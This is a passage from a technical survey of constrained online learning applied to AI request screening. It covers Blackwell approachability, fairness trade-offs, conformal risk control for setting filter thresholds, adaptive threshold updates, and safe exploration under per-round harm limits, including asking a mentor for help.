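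They also point out that Blackwell's algorithm can keep aiming at the original target and still approach the expanded one, if expansion is measured by straight-line distance. In the screening example, the refusal rule e₁/(e₁ + e₂) can stay the same. If both limits are 0.2, this rule brings the average to within about 0.07 of the target in the long run, and no rule can guarantee a smaller distance.

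### Fairness requirements that conflict

Limits for different groups of people can conflict in less obvious ways. *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz, 2021) uses the reply condition to determine which requirements a system can meet at the same time. In the paper's main setting, the system sees some features of each person but learns the person's group only after deciding. The features and groups come from a fixed distribution, while an opponent controls the outcomes.

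One task is to forecast a yes-or-no outcome. The forecasts are *calibrated* if the outcome happens about as often as predicted, for example on about 30% of the occasions when the forecast is 30%. *Demographic parity* requires the average forecast to be the same for two groups. The system can always achieve overall calibration and parity together because the reply condition holds. If the system knew the opponent's probabilities, it could give everyone the population's average probability, which would be correct overall and identical for both groups.

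Low regret within each group is harder. Chzhen and colleagues prove that it is possible if the features reveal the group, or if the group does not affect the payoffs and the opponent cannot see the group. They also give counterexamples in which the features only partly reveal the group and the requirement fails.

Calibration *within each group* generally conflicts with demographic parity. The trade-off depends on how much the features of the two groups differ. Let V be the total variation distance between their feature distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the features always reveal the group. Suppose the operator accepts a gap δ between the groups' average forecasts, with δ between 0 and V. For finely graded forecasts, the lowest calibration error that the system can guarantee, added over both groups, is approximately

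- V − δ if the opponent cannot see the group,
- 1 − δ if the opponent can see it.

With V = 0.4 and an accepted gap of 0.1, the lowest guaranteed error is 0.3 against an opponent who cannot see the group and 0.9 against one who can. Even with the full gap of 0.4, the error against the opponent who sees the group is 0.6. This opponent can make every outcome "yes" in one group and "no" in the other, even if the groups have identical features. A forecast of 50% for everyone is then wrong by 0.5 in each group, which adds up to 1.

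An operator does not usually know V or the size of each group in advance. Chzhen and colleagues show that the system can still approach the true target by estimating it from data and updating the estimate after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, if the estimates improve quickly enough. This result requires the distribution of features and groups to stay fixed. If an opponent could also change who arrives, past data might not reveal the right target.

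### Games with unknown losses

Blackwell's algorithm needs to know which loss vector follows from each pair of actions. Mannor and colleagues drop this assumption and let the opponent choose an arbitrary loss vector for each of the system's actions in every round, so the operator cannot work out in advance which limits are achievable. Doing as well as the best fixed mixture of actions in hindsight is a natural alternative goal, but Mannor and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general with several losses, although it is possible with one.

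Their example has two costs, and the aim is to keep the larger average cost as low as possible. The opponent can create two situations:

| | Costs of action 1 | Costs of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation A | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |
| Situation B | (4, 3) | (5, 0) |

If the opponent always creates situation A, the best fixed choice is action 1, and the larger of its two average costs is 4. To match this, the system has to choose action 1 almost every time. But after a long time, the opponent can switch to situation B for equally long. In hindsight, always choosing action 2 would have given average costs of (2.5, 2.5). The system averaged (3, 4) over the first half, and the best it can do now is keep choosing action 1, which brings its overall average to (3.5, 3.5). Choosing action 2 more often in the first half would have prepared it for the switch, but it would then have missed the target of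 4 if the switch never came.

The screening example avoids this problem. Its best result in hindsight is q(1 − q) for each loss, where q is the share of harmful requests over the whole run. This function is concave, so its graph has no dip like the one from 4 to 2.5 in the two-cost example. Mannor and colleagues prove that the system can always approach the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the hindsight result, and here the two are the same. If 10% of the requests turn out to be harmful, a suitable strategy can therefore keep both averages near 0.09, even without knowing the share in advance and with an opponent choosing the order of the requests.

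In the two-cost example, the concave target is too easy to meet. It allows the larger of the two costs to be 4 for every mix of situations, while always choosing action 1 gives 3.5 for an even mix. Mannor and colleagues therefore propose a family of stricter targets. The operator specifies how the system would respond if it knew the average losses, and the target depends on the results of those responses. The algorithm works in blocks of 1, 2, 3, ... rounds and starts a new no-regret algorithm in each block to correct the accumulated error. After T rounds, the distance to the target shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for Blackwell's algorithm. They leave open which of these targets is best.

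A system can also do better when its opponent does not use every available option. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (2026) starts from a rule for replying to each possible opponent choice. If the opponent's choices settle into a smaller region, the system's average approaches a correspondingly smaller target. In the screening example, suppose each round is a large batch of requests and the harmful share of each batch settles between 5% and 15%. The reply p = q would then bring both averages down to at most about 0.13, compared with the worst-case limit of 0.25.

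### When the best action is too hard to compute

Choosing the right mixture is easy when the only actions are to answer and to refuse. In other systems, each action is a complicated plan, and finding the best one may be NP-hard. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (Garber and Massalha, 2025) gives the example of choosing, in every round, a vertex cover, which is a set of points in a network that touches every link. A target may then be approachable in theory even though no known efficient algorithm can approach it.

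Many such problems have fast approximation algorithms, which find an action whose objective value is at most α times the minimum. Garber and Massalha prove that a system with such an algorithm can approach the set of loss vectors in which every entry is at most α times the matching entry of some vector in the original target. When each loss has its own limit, this multiplies every limit by α. Vertex cover has an algorithm with α = 2, so an approachable limit of 0.1 would become 0.2. The result requires nonnegative losses and an operator who never prefers a higher loss to a lower one.

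The second requirement matters because scaling up the target is not enough. Suppose the only acceptable loss vector is (1, 1), and the approximation algorithm always returns an action with losses (α, 1). The system can reach neither (1, 1) nor the scaled vector (α, α). But (α, 1) is no worse than (α, α) in either entry, so an operator who accepts (α, α) should accept (α, 1) too.

Over T rounds, the distance to the looser target still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the system calls the approximation algorithm on the order of T² times. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 calls per round in a run of 10,000 rounds. If the opponent's actions are also hard to optimise over, and an algorithm for them finds at least a fraction γ of the maximum, the limits grow by a factor of α/γ and the number of calls to the algorithm for the system's own actions rises to the order of T³.

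## Setting thresholds from held-out data and adjusting them in use

Another way to control a deployed model is to leave it unchanged and put a filter around it. The filter scores each request or reply and intervenes when the score crosses a threshold, for example by refusing the request or sending it to a person. The operator chooses the threshold using labelled examples held out from training, and can keep adjusting it while the system is in use.

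Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, argue that fine-tuning fixes a single balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Changing that balance takes new data and retraining, which is often impossible for customers who can use a model only through an API. Their filter needs a few hundred logged examples. A primary model scores the possible answers, and the system uses the top-scoring answer if it leads the others by more than a threshold λ. Otherwise a guardian, either a more cautious model or a human expert, chooses among the top-scoring answer and those within λ of it. The limit applies to the difference between the guardian's score for the best of all the answers and its score for the best one the primary model kept, so the guarantee depends on the guardian's judgement.

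### How conformal risk control sets a threshold

Overman and Bayati set λ by *conformal risk control*. This method requires the calibration cases and the next case to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed population are exchangeable, but requests from an attacker who studies the filter are not. The loss must also have a known maximum B and never rise as the filter gets stricter. With n calibration cases and a limit α, the operator picks the least strict threshold for which

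(total loss on the calibration cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The term B allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. If losses are 0 or 1, B is 1. With 999 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the total calibration loss plus 1 can be at most 50, which is 5% of 1,000, so the threshold may allow at most 49 errors on the calibration cases.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a short proof that this works. If the operator could also see the next case, they could choose the least strict threshold with at most 50 errors among all 1,000 cases. The next case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so it would be an error with probability at most 5%. The real threshold allows at most 49 errors among the 999 cases, and therefore at most 50 among the 1,000, so it is at least as strict as the hypothetical one. Since a stricter filter never increases the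 loss, the 5% bound still holds.

Low limits require a lot of calibration data. Even a filter that makes no errors on n calibration cases passes only if 1/(n + 1) is at most the limit α, so NIST's limit of one false acceptance in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 cases.

In the screening example, the system has no information about individual requests, so its filter can only draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each request and refuse it if the number is below p. Suppose 40% of requests are harmful and the harm limit is 0.25. The operator may then allow 249 harmful answers in 999 cases, which gives p of about 0.38. This is nearly the best fixed policy, p = 0.375, and the operator reaches it without estimating the harmful share. Calibration alone cannot reduce wrongful refusals, but a more informative score would.

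A limit of 0.25 on wrongful refusals pushes the threshold the other way. Both limits can be met here, but if half the requests are harmful, usually no threshold passes both checks.

### In expectation or with 95% confidence

Conformal risk control limits the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold whose true error rate is too high. Suppose the 999 calibration cases are independent, no two scores are equal, and the operator uses the full allowance of 49 errors. The true error rate then averages 5% over possible calibration sets, but it exceeds 5% for about 48% of them and 6.2% for about 5%.

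*Learn Then Test* gives a stronger guarantee, that all the limits hold together with a chosen confidence such as 95%. It works as follows:

1. The operator lists candidate settings of the thresholds in advance.
2. For each setting, a statistical test on held-out data checks the hypothesis that the setting breaks at least one limit.
3. Because one of many bad settings could pass by luck, the operator makes every test stricter. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error probability by the number of tests.
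4. The operator uses the most useful setting that passes.

The check that HC-RLHF makes after training is a test of this kind with a single candidate. For a limit of 5% and 999 independent cases, an exact binomial test gives these allowances:

| Guarantee | Errors allowed |
|---|---|
| At most 5% in expectation | 49 |
| At most 5% with 95% confidence, one candidate | 38 |
| At most 5% with 95% confidence, 100 candidates | 28 |

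*Pareto Testing*, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the number of candidates by testing only settings on the Pareto frontier. *MultiRisk* points out that this does not help when every setting is on the frontier. With a single filter, every setting typically is, because any loosening lowers one loss and raises another.

If a guarantee in expectation is enough, several limits require a much smaller safety margin. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, note that conformal risk control already covers any number of losses that all fall as the same filter gets stricter. The operator can calibrate a threshold for each loss and use the strictest. This suits separate limits on categories of harm, such as self-harm and privacy violations. With 286 test requests per category, as in the earlier example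 with 14 categories, a 5% limit allows 13 errors, or 4.5%.

Keeping each error rate within its limit in expectation gives little assurance that all the rates will be within their limits at once. If three filters were each calibrated on a separate set of 999 cases to keep the expected error rate at or below 5%, all three true error rates would meet that limit only about one time in seven.

### Dividing one limit among several models

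A total limit can also be divided into parts. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a cascade that passes each query from cheaper to more expensive models until one is confident enough to answer. At most one model's answer is accepted per query, so the total error rate is the sum of the models' contributions, where each contribution is the number of wrong answers accepted from that model divided by the number of all queries. For example, a model that answers 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong has a 20% error rate on its own answers but adds only 2 percentage points to the total.

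The operator gives each model a share of the total limit and checks the model against that share on separate held-out data. If any model fails its check, the system switches to a fallback policy. In tests on three question-answering benchmarks with a total limit of 45%, all the models passed. The share of queries with an accepted wrong answer was 1.3 to 2 percentage points lower than with a single check on the whole cascade. However, a 45% limit is very loose, and it excludes queries on which no model is confident, even though the system still answers them.

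### What MultiRisk's budgets limit

*MultiRisk* sets several thresholds in order of priority. Each reply gets a list of scores, for example for danger and then for uncertainty, and each score has its own threshold and its own intervention. The first score above its threshold triggers its intervention, and a reply that passes every filter goes out unchanged. The operator sets a budget for the expected cost of each intervention. The algorithm then works through the list:

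1. It sets the first threshold as low as the first budget allows, after adding the highest possible cost for the next case, as in conformal risk control.
2. It applies the first filter to the calibration cases and sets the second threshold as low as the second budget allows.
3. It continues in this way to the last filter.

Suppose there are 999 calibration cases, every intervention counts as 1, and the budgets are 0.05 for the first filter and 0.03 for the second. The first filter may stop 49 replies and the second may stop 29 of the remaining 950, so 921 go out unchanged.

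A higher first threshold lets more replies reach the second filter, which could then exceed its budget. If costs vary, the algorithm therefore also computes a higher, more cautious version of the first threshold and uses it when setting the second. With these corrections, the expected cost of every intervention stays within its budget if the data are exchangeable.

The budgets limit how much the filters intervene, but not how much harm gets through. In the example, the filters intervene on at most 8% of replies in expectation. If 20% of replies are harmful, then in expectation at least 12% of all replies are harmful and go out unchanged. To limit harm, an operator has to define the loss as harmful replies sent out, which ordinary conformal risk control handles.

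The experiment in *MultiRisk* used replies from Alpaca-7B to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. It had 500 calibration cases and 500 test cases, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The filters used the two harm scores and the measure of uncertainty mentioned earlier. All three interventions gave the same refusal, and a learned reward model set the penalty for it according to how unhelpful it was. The algorithm aimed to minimise the total unhelpfulness of the replies the system sent unchanged. The system used the harm scores to decide which replies to refuse, but neither the budgets nor the objective measured harm.

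The researchers raised one budget at a time from 10% to 50% of the maximum cost and kept the other two at 10%. The three costs stayed close to their budgets, and *MultiRisk* achieved a lower objective cost than three versions of Learn Then Test. However, the comparison favours *MultiRisk* because the researchers converted Learn Then Test's guarantee into an expected cost by assuming the maximum cost whenever the guarantee fails. With a budget of 10% and an error probability of 5%, this leaves Learn Then Test a budget of only about 5.3%. A simpler version of *MultiRisk* without the corrections performed almost as well, but it can greatly exceed its budgets when the calibration set is small compared with the possible costs.

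### Losses that can rise as the filter gets stricter

Some useful limits don't fit conformal risk control because a stricter filter can increase the loss. For example, if a system answers 100 requests and gets two wrong, the error rate among answered requests is 2%, but a stricter filter that blocks 50 of the correct answers raises it to 4%. Standard conformal risk control can fail arbitrarily badly on such losses.

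Angelopoulos replaces the requirement of a steadily falling loss with *stability*, which means that adding or removing one calibration case changes the risk very little. If instability can add at most b to the expected loss, the operator can aim for α − b and still meet the limit α. For the error rate among answered requests, b depends on how many cases the threshold moves past when one calibration case is removed. If the largest such move averages two cases, then b is about 0.4 percentage points with 999 calibration cases, so the operator would aim for about 4.6% to guarantee 5%. The operator can estimate this average by resampling the data.

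Without such structure, the bound is much looser. Angelopoulos also gives a bound for any loss between 0 and 1, provided the cases are independent and the strictest threshold has no loss. With 999 cases and 101 possible thresholds, this bound adds about 7.5 percentage points, which is more than the 5% limit itself. With 100,000 cases, it adds about 0.8 points.

Conformal risk control can also be too cautious. With 50 calibration cases, losses of 0 or 1 and a limit of 15%, the total loss plus 1 can be at most 7.65, so the threshold may allow six errors and leave 0.65 of an error unused. Bai and Ramdas developed *recertification*, which calculates the unused amount for each possible sample and redistributes it among the cases. The new threshold is never stricter than the original. They tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, with a system that lists possible labels for each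 image. With the same number of calibration cases and the same limit, conformal risk control had an average error of 14.21%. Repeated recertification raised this to 14.95% and shortened the average list from 10.77 labels to 8.92. The theory also covers several losses with separate limits, but this experiment had only one.

### Moving the threshold after each error

All these methods calibrate once and rely on future cases resembling the calibration cases. Like any fixed policy, the filter can therefore exceed its limits when the mix of requests changes.

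*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, removes this assumption by making the filter stricter after each error and slightly looser after each case without one. The original method adjusts the error level used to compute the threshold. A later version, *quantile tracking*, adjusts the threshold directly. For the harm limit in the screening example, the rule could be

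new p = max(0, p + 0.05(h − 0.25)),

where h is 1 if the system has just answered a harmful request and 0 otherwise. Each harmful answer raises p by 0.0375, and every other outcome lowers it by 0.0125, but not below 0. If the harmful share rises from 40% to 60%, p moves from about 0.375 to about 0.58, and the harm rate returns to about 0.25.

The rule also limits harm when an opponent chooses the requests. Once p reaches 1, the system refuses everything, so p never exceeds 1.0375. Adding up the changes in p over T requests shows that the number of harmful answers is at most 0.25T + 1.0375/0.05, or about 0.25T + 21. After 10,000 requests, the harm rate is at most 0.2521 for any sequence of requests.

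Without the floor at 0, 9,000 harmless requests would lower p to about −112, and the system would then answer about 3,000 harmful requests in a row before p rose above 0. Blackwell's algorithm can have the same weakness. With the floor, the system answers at most 770 harmful requests in any run of 3,000. The rule does not limit wrongful refusals.

### Gradient equilibrium

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, place this kind of update in a general framework. At each step the system has a parameter θ, such as a threshold, and observes a gradient g, which gives the direction in which the current loss rises fastest. A sequence of parameters is in *gradient equilibrium* if the average of these gradients tends to zero. The standard method moves θ against the gradient by a constant step size η:

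new θ = θ − ηg.

Adding up these steps over T rounds shows that the average gradient is (first θ − last θ)/(ηT), which goes to zero as T grows if θ stays bounded. θ stays bounded if the gradient pushes it back whenever it gets too large in either direction.

The meaning of gradient equilibrium depends on the loss. With squared error, the average prediction approaches the average outcome. With the loss used in quantile tracking, the error rate approaches its target.

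Gradient equilibrium and low regret are different goals, as the loss |θ| shows. If θ alternates between 1 and −1, the gradients cancel, but the average loss stays at 1 even though the best fixed choice, θ = 0, would have had no loss. If θ shrinks towards zero but stays positive, the regret per round approaches zero while every gradient equals 1. Gradient descent with slowly shrinking steps can achieve both goals under suitable conditions.

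In one experiment, researchers predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, using records from a Boston hospital's intensive-care units. They kept the original prediction model and added a correction for each ethnic group and marital status, which they updated after each patient. The average error within every group approached zero, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Individual predictions can still be inaccurate, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out within a group. When they used quantile tracking on the same data, larger steps brought the error rate to its target faster but made the predicted quantiles less accurate.

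Another experiment used Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous replies from two language models and vote for the better one. These votes can be used to compute Elo scores, a type of rating from chess. After each vote, the winner's score rises and the loser's falls by the same amount, and the change is larger when the result is more surprising. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this is gradient descent. If the scores stay bounded, the average predicted win rate of each model that appears often enough approaches its actual win rate, even if an adversary chooses the pairings. In the experiment, the largest step size closed the gap between these rates fastest but gave the least accurate predictions. A small penalty on large scores guarantees that scores stay bounded, but it left a small gap.

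### Why gradient equilibrium and approachability are equivalent

Lee and colleagues prove that an algorithm for gradient equilibrium can also solve Blackwell's approachability problem, and vice versa, with the same convergence rate up to constant factors.

One part of the proof treats the negative gradient as the loss vector and zero as the only acceptable average. An approachability algorithm then supplies a direction, and the system sets θ far out in that direction, where the gradient pushes it back. The proof also shows that Blackwell's half-space condition is necessary and sufficient for gradient equilibrium. The earlier condition, that gradients push large parameters back, is sufficient but not necessary.

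In the other direction, the parameter becomes a list of weights on the limits. The screening system can use this method to keep both limits of 0.25. It starts with w₁ = w₂ = 0 and repeats these steps:

1. It refuses with probability w₁/(w₁ + w₂), or takes any action if both weights are 0.
2. It adds the new loss minus 0.25 to each weight.
3. It resets any negative weight to 0.

The refusal probability satisfies Blackwell's half-space condition, so the expected squared length of the weight vector grows by at most 0.625 per request. The total excess over each limit is at most the corresponding weight. After T requests, the typical average excess is therefore at most about 0.79/√T, or 0.008 after 10,000 requests. Unlike the rule for harm alone, this method also requires knowing whether each refused request was harmless.

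Multiplying every update by the same step size would scale both weights by the same factor and leave the refusal probability unchanged, so the operator doesn't need to tune a step size. Lee and colleagues use this property to build low-regret algorithms that can be run without knowing the size of the losses or the length of the run in advance.

Lee and colleagues convert existing low-regret algorithms into methods for reaching gradient equilibrium. Some of these methods have smaller error when gradients are predictable, and others have error bounds that hold over every stretch of time. The second kind helps an operator who must meet a limit every week, since a yearly average can stay below the limit even when one week exceeds it.

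## Requiring every decision to respect the limits

A limit that holds over every week still allows serious harm on a single day, and a good average afterwards does not make up for harm that nobody can undo. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call any irreparable harm a "catastrophe", including medical errors, vehicle crashes and accidents with autonomous weapons. They also point out that a low average risk can add up to a high total risk. If each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one is only about 37%. They therefore judge a system by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round.

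Most research on per-round limits requires less than keeping every decision within them. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) distinguishes *soft constraints*, where the total excess over the limit may grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds, from *hard constraints*, which must hold in every round with high probability. Even a hard constraint usually applies to the expected harm from the system's choice, so a choice that satisfies it can still do harm by chance.

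### What the demand costs in the screening example

If the expected losses must respect the limits c₁ and c₂ in every round, whichever kind of request arrives, the system faces the same condition as a fixed refusal probability:

c₁ + c₂ ≥ 1.

Remembering earlier rounds does not help here because a loss above the limit in any round breaks the limit, whatever happened before. So although Blackwell's algorithm can keep limits of 0.25 each on average, no algorithm can keep them in every round.

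The system can meet any limits if it has a third action, which is to pass a request to a person who always judges correctly, at a fixed cost k. Suppose it answers with probability a, refuses with probability r and passes the request on otherwise. The limits then require only that a is at most c₁ and r is at most c₂. When c₁ + c₂ is below 1, the system has to pass on at least 1 − c₁ − c₂ of all requests, at an average cost of at least k(1 − c₁ − c₂) per request.

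Limiting only the running averages requires fewer handovers than requiring every decision to respect the limits. By Blackwell's reply condition, the worst-case share of decisions handed over is then 1 − (√c₁ + √c₂)² whenever √c₁ + √c₂ < 1.

| Limit on each loss | Share passed on, limits in every round | Worst-case share passed on, limits on averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 60% |
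| 0.01 | 98% | 96% |

When the limits are strict, requiring every round to meet them makes little difference in the worst case, but a much larger one with ordinary users. If 1% of requests are harmful and both limits are 0.01, a system that has to meet the limits only on average can answer every request, while one that must meet them in every round, whether the request is harmful or harmless, abstains on 98% of requests.

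The fallback also has to be very reliable. If the person wrongly answered 2% of the harmful requests, per-round limits of 0.01 would again be impossible to meet.

### How a system can learn while staying safe

The per-round requirement is easier to meet if the mix of requests is fixed, even if the system does not know the mix at first. Suppose the only limit is 0.25 on expected harm, so q(1 − p) must be at most 0.25 in every round. Any p of at least 0.75 is then safe for every q, including p = 1, which means refusing everything.

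As labelled requests arrive, the system can rule out some values of q. Suppose the data are consistent with any q from 0.35 to 0.45, and the true value is 0.40. There are then three sets of refusal probabilities to consider:

- The *pessimistic set* contains the choices that are safe for every remaining q, which are those with p of at least 0.444.
- The truly safe choices have p of at least 0.375.
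- The *optimistic set* contains the choices that are safe for at least one remaining q, which are those with p of at least 0.286.

The system chooses only from the pessimistic set, so it stays within the limit as long as the true q is among the remaining values. With p = 0.444, the harm rate is 0.222 and the wrongful refusal rate is 0.267, compared with 0.225 under the best safe policy. More data brings both sets closer to the true one.

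The same idea works when safety depends on where a system goes. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that a safety score changes by at most L per unit of distance. If L is 1 and the required minimum score is 0.7, every state within a distance of 0.2 from a state that scores at least 0.9 must also be safe. The system can visit those states, measure their scores and extend the safe region again. It only enters states whose safety follows from a state already known to be safe, so it never enters an unsafe one, provided that its confidence bounds hold.

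All these methods need a known safe starting point. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025), which studies limits that change slowly, explains that without one, even the first action might break a limit. Some problems provide a safe starting point. In *Safety by Design* (2026), the zero action always has zero cost, so it is safe under any positive limit. That paper also limits the realised cost in each round instead of the expected cost, which is closer to what irreparable harms require.

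### Guarantees for learning under unknown limits

The system in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) explores before it optimises. It chooses a list of numbers, such as power settings, under several linear limits with unknown coefficients. It starts from a baseline action known to stay below every limit by a known margin. For an initial period, it makes random changes to the baseline, small enough to stay within that margin, and takes noisy readings of the limited quantities. It then estimates the coefficients, builds a pessimistic safe set and optimises within it.

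With high probability, the system breaks no limit in any round and its regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3). Exploring for T₀ rounds adds at most about T₀ to the regret, and the remaining estimation error adds about 1/√T₀ in each later round. The total, T₀ + T/√T₀, is smallest when T₀ is of order T^(2/3), which makes the regret the same order.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) reduces the regret to roughly √T for linear losses and limits by learning and optimising at the same time. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is 1,000 instead of 10,000. In each round, an ordinary learning algorithm recommends an action from the optimistic set. The system then shrinks this action towards zero until it is in the pessimistic set. The method requires every action within some distance b of zero to be safe, and the regret bound is proportional to 1/b.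 With m limits, the bound is m times as large. For general limits, the paper proves that a suitable algorithm exists but does not always provide a practical one.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study systems whose actions affect later states. An opponent chooses the main losses, but the transition probabilities and expected costs are fixed. The system knows a baseline policy that stays below every limit by at least d. At the start of each episode it runs either the baseline, with probability λ, or a new policy. If the limit is α, the baseline costs at most β and the new policy costs at most w, the expected cost is within the limit when λβ + (1 − λ)w ≤ α. When w exceeds α, this gives

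λ = (w − α)/(w − β).

In the screening example, suppose the new policy answers everything and q is at most 0.45, so w = 0.45. If the baseline refuses everything, β is 0 and λ is 0.20/0.45, or 0.444, the same as the pessimistic choice of p. But if the baseline's harm rate could be as high as 0.24, which barely meets the limit, λ rises to 0.20/0.21, and the system has to run the baseline 95% of the time, leaving very little room to explore.

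Zuo and Stradi reduce this cost by first looking for a better baseline. Let ρ be the largest margin that any policy can achieve. Their algorithm safely finds a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 in about 1/(dρ) episodes and then uses it as the new baseline. Leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem, the regret is

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

With T = 1,000,000, ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the two terms are 10,000 and 1,000. Keeping the original baseline would give a bound of √T/d, or 100,000. They also prove that no algorithm that keeps the limits in every episode can improve on the dependence on T, d and ρ, apart from logarithmic factors. The thin starting margin therefore causes an unavoidable loss, but that loss occurs only once.

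A system that does not know a safe policy will violate some limits while finding one. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, show that if a strictly safe policy exists, the total amount by which the system exceeds its limits can stay below a constant however long it runs. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar result for systems with several objectives. If the system knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can estimate them cautiously and avoid violations altogether. Their limits apply either to the expected total cost over an episode or to the expected cost at particular steps.

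These guarantees cover expected losses, so they share the weakness of the one-coin policy. In the mixing example with λ = 0.444, the system has a 55.6% chance of answering every request in an episode. An operator worried about a single irreparable error needs a limit on realised losses or a much lower limit on expected losses.

### Safe exploration for language models

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) require every version of the model that produces replies for human judges during training to meet all the harmlessness limits in expectation. This includes versions the algorithm creates only to test small changes. Training starts from a model that already meets the limits with some margin.

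The method adds a *log barrier* to the objective, which is a penalty that grows without bound as the margin below a limit approaches zero. In the screening example with q = 0.4 and a harm limit of 0.25, the developer would minimise

0.6p − η ln(0.4p − 0.15),

where η sets the strength of the barrier. The best policy stays 2η/3 below the limit. With η = 0.03, the harm rate is 0.23 and the wrongful refusal rate is 0.255, which is 0.03 above the optimum. Because the true margins are unknown, Chen and colleagues use cautious estimates of them and choose steps small enough not to cross a limit.

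In experiments that included a language-model task, the new method stayed within the limits throughout training. A primal-dual method repeatedly exceeded them but came closer to the best achievable reward. The theoretical bound on the number of human judgements includes a term that grows with the fifth power of the number of model parameters, so it gives no practical figure for a large model.

### Keeping the running average inside a boundary

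An operator may need the average to stay within limits throughout, without needing every decision to be safe. Fournier, Kuperwasser and colleagues (2018), in *Approachability with Constraints*, ask when a system can drive its average loss vector to a target set A while keeping the average in a set D after every round. They give the example of a student who must keep an average grade above some level to retain a fellowship.

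If D is convex and open, meaning that it excludes its own boundary, the system can do this exactly when two conditions hold:

- The part of A that lies in D is approachable in Blackwell's sense, with the boundaries of both sets included.
- The system has a *safe action*, whose loss vector lies in D whatever the opponent does.

The system normally follows Blackwell's algorithm, but it takes the safe action whenever the average after t rounds is within 3/t of leaving D. A single decision cannot move the average that far, so the average never leaves D. With high probability, the system takes the safe action only on the order of √t times in t rounds. The average still approaches the target at the usual rate of 1/√t.

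In the screening example, suppose both averages must approach 0.25 or less and always stay below 0.3. This is impossible if the system can only answer or refuse, because an error in the first round makes one of the averages 1. It becomes possible if the system can also pass requests to a person, because that gives it a safe action and Blackwell's algorithm can already keep both limits of 0.25. The system sends the first few requests and occasional later ones to a person, and the share it sends tends to zero. If the limits of 0.25 applied to the expected losses in every round, it would have to send half of all requests to a person forever.

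As with Blackwell's algorithm, a long series of harmless requests still allows a later burst of harm. The guarantee is suitable when the average itself triggers a penalty, as with the fellowship, but it does not protect against irreparable harm.

The requirement that D be open also matters in practice. Fournier and colleagues give an example in which the average may touch the boundary but not cross it, and the safe action keeps it exactly on the boundary. Any action that leads to the target might then push the average across on its first use. If D is not convex, the two conditions are not sufficient, and a complete characterisation remains an open problem.

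### Can a safe system be too cautious to learn?

Sridharan and Yoo show that a system restricted to actions proven safe may never discover better ones. In their example, the only action known to be safe is zero, where every possible linear constraint has the value zero. Taking that action reveals nothing, so the safe set never grows and the system has to repeat the action forever. More generally, if the system can learn everything about its safe actions and still not certify a better one, any algorithm that respects the limit in every round has regret that grows in proportion to T.

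One solution is to set a limit that leaves the system room to explore. In the screening example, a system that learns a request's label only by answering it could never explore under a harm limit of zero. Under a limit of 0.25 on expected harm, it can answer a quarter of requests from the start, even if all of them might be harmful. The operator can also relax the requirement that every decision respect the limits. Sridharan and Yoo prove that if the total excess over the limits only has to grow slowly, the system can choose directly from the optimistic set, which avoids the problem of a safe set that cannot grow.

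Neither concession may be acceptable when a harm is irreparable, and Plaut and colleagues propose asking for help instead. Their system follows a learned policy in familiar situations and asks a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a medical AI, what to do in unfamiliar ones. A situation counts as familiar if it is close to one in which the mentor chose the action the system now plans to take. The system can thus learn about a dangerous action without trying it.

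Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a system that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. They get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, and that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds with a question then go to zero as the run gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to systems whose actions have permanent effects and shows that they can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor.

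This is a good answer to the claim that safe systems can never become useful, but the rates are slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the 2025 bound on the number of questions over T rounds is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, this allows questions in about 3% of a million rounds for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. The bound on extra risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds for n = 1 and about 4 million times as many for n = 10.

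## When a policy without memory is enough

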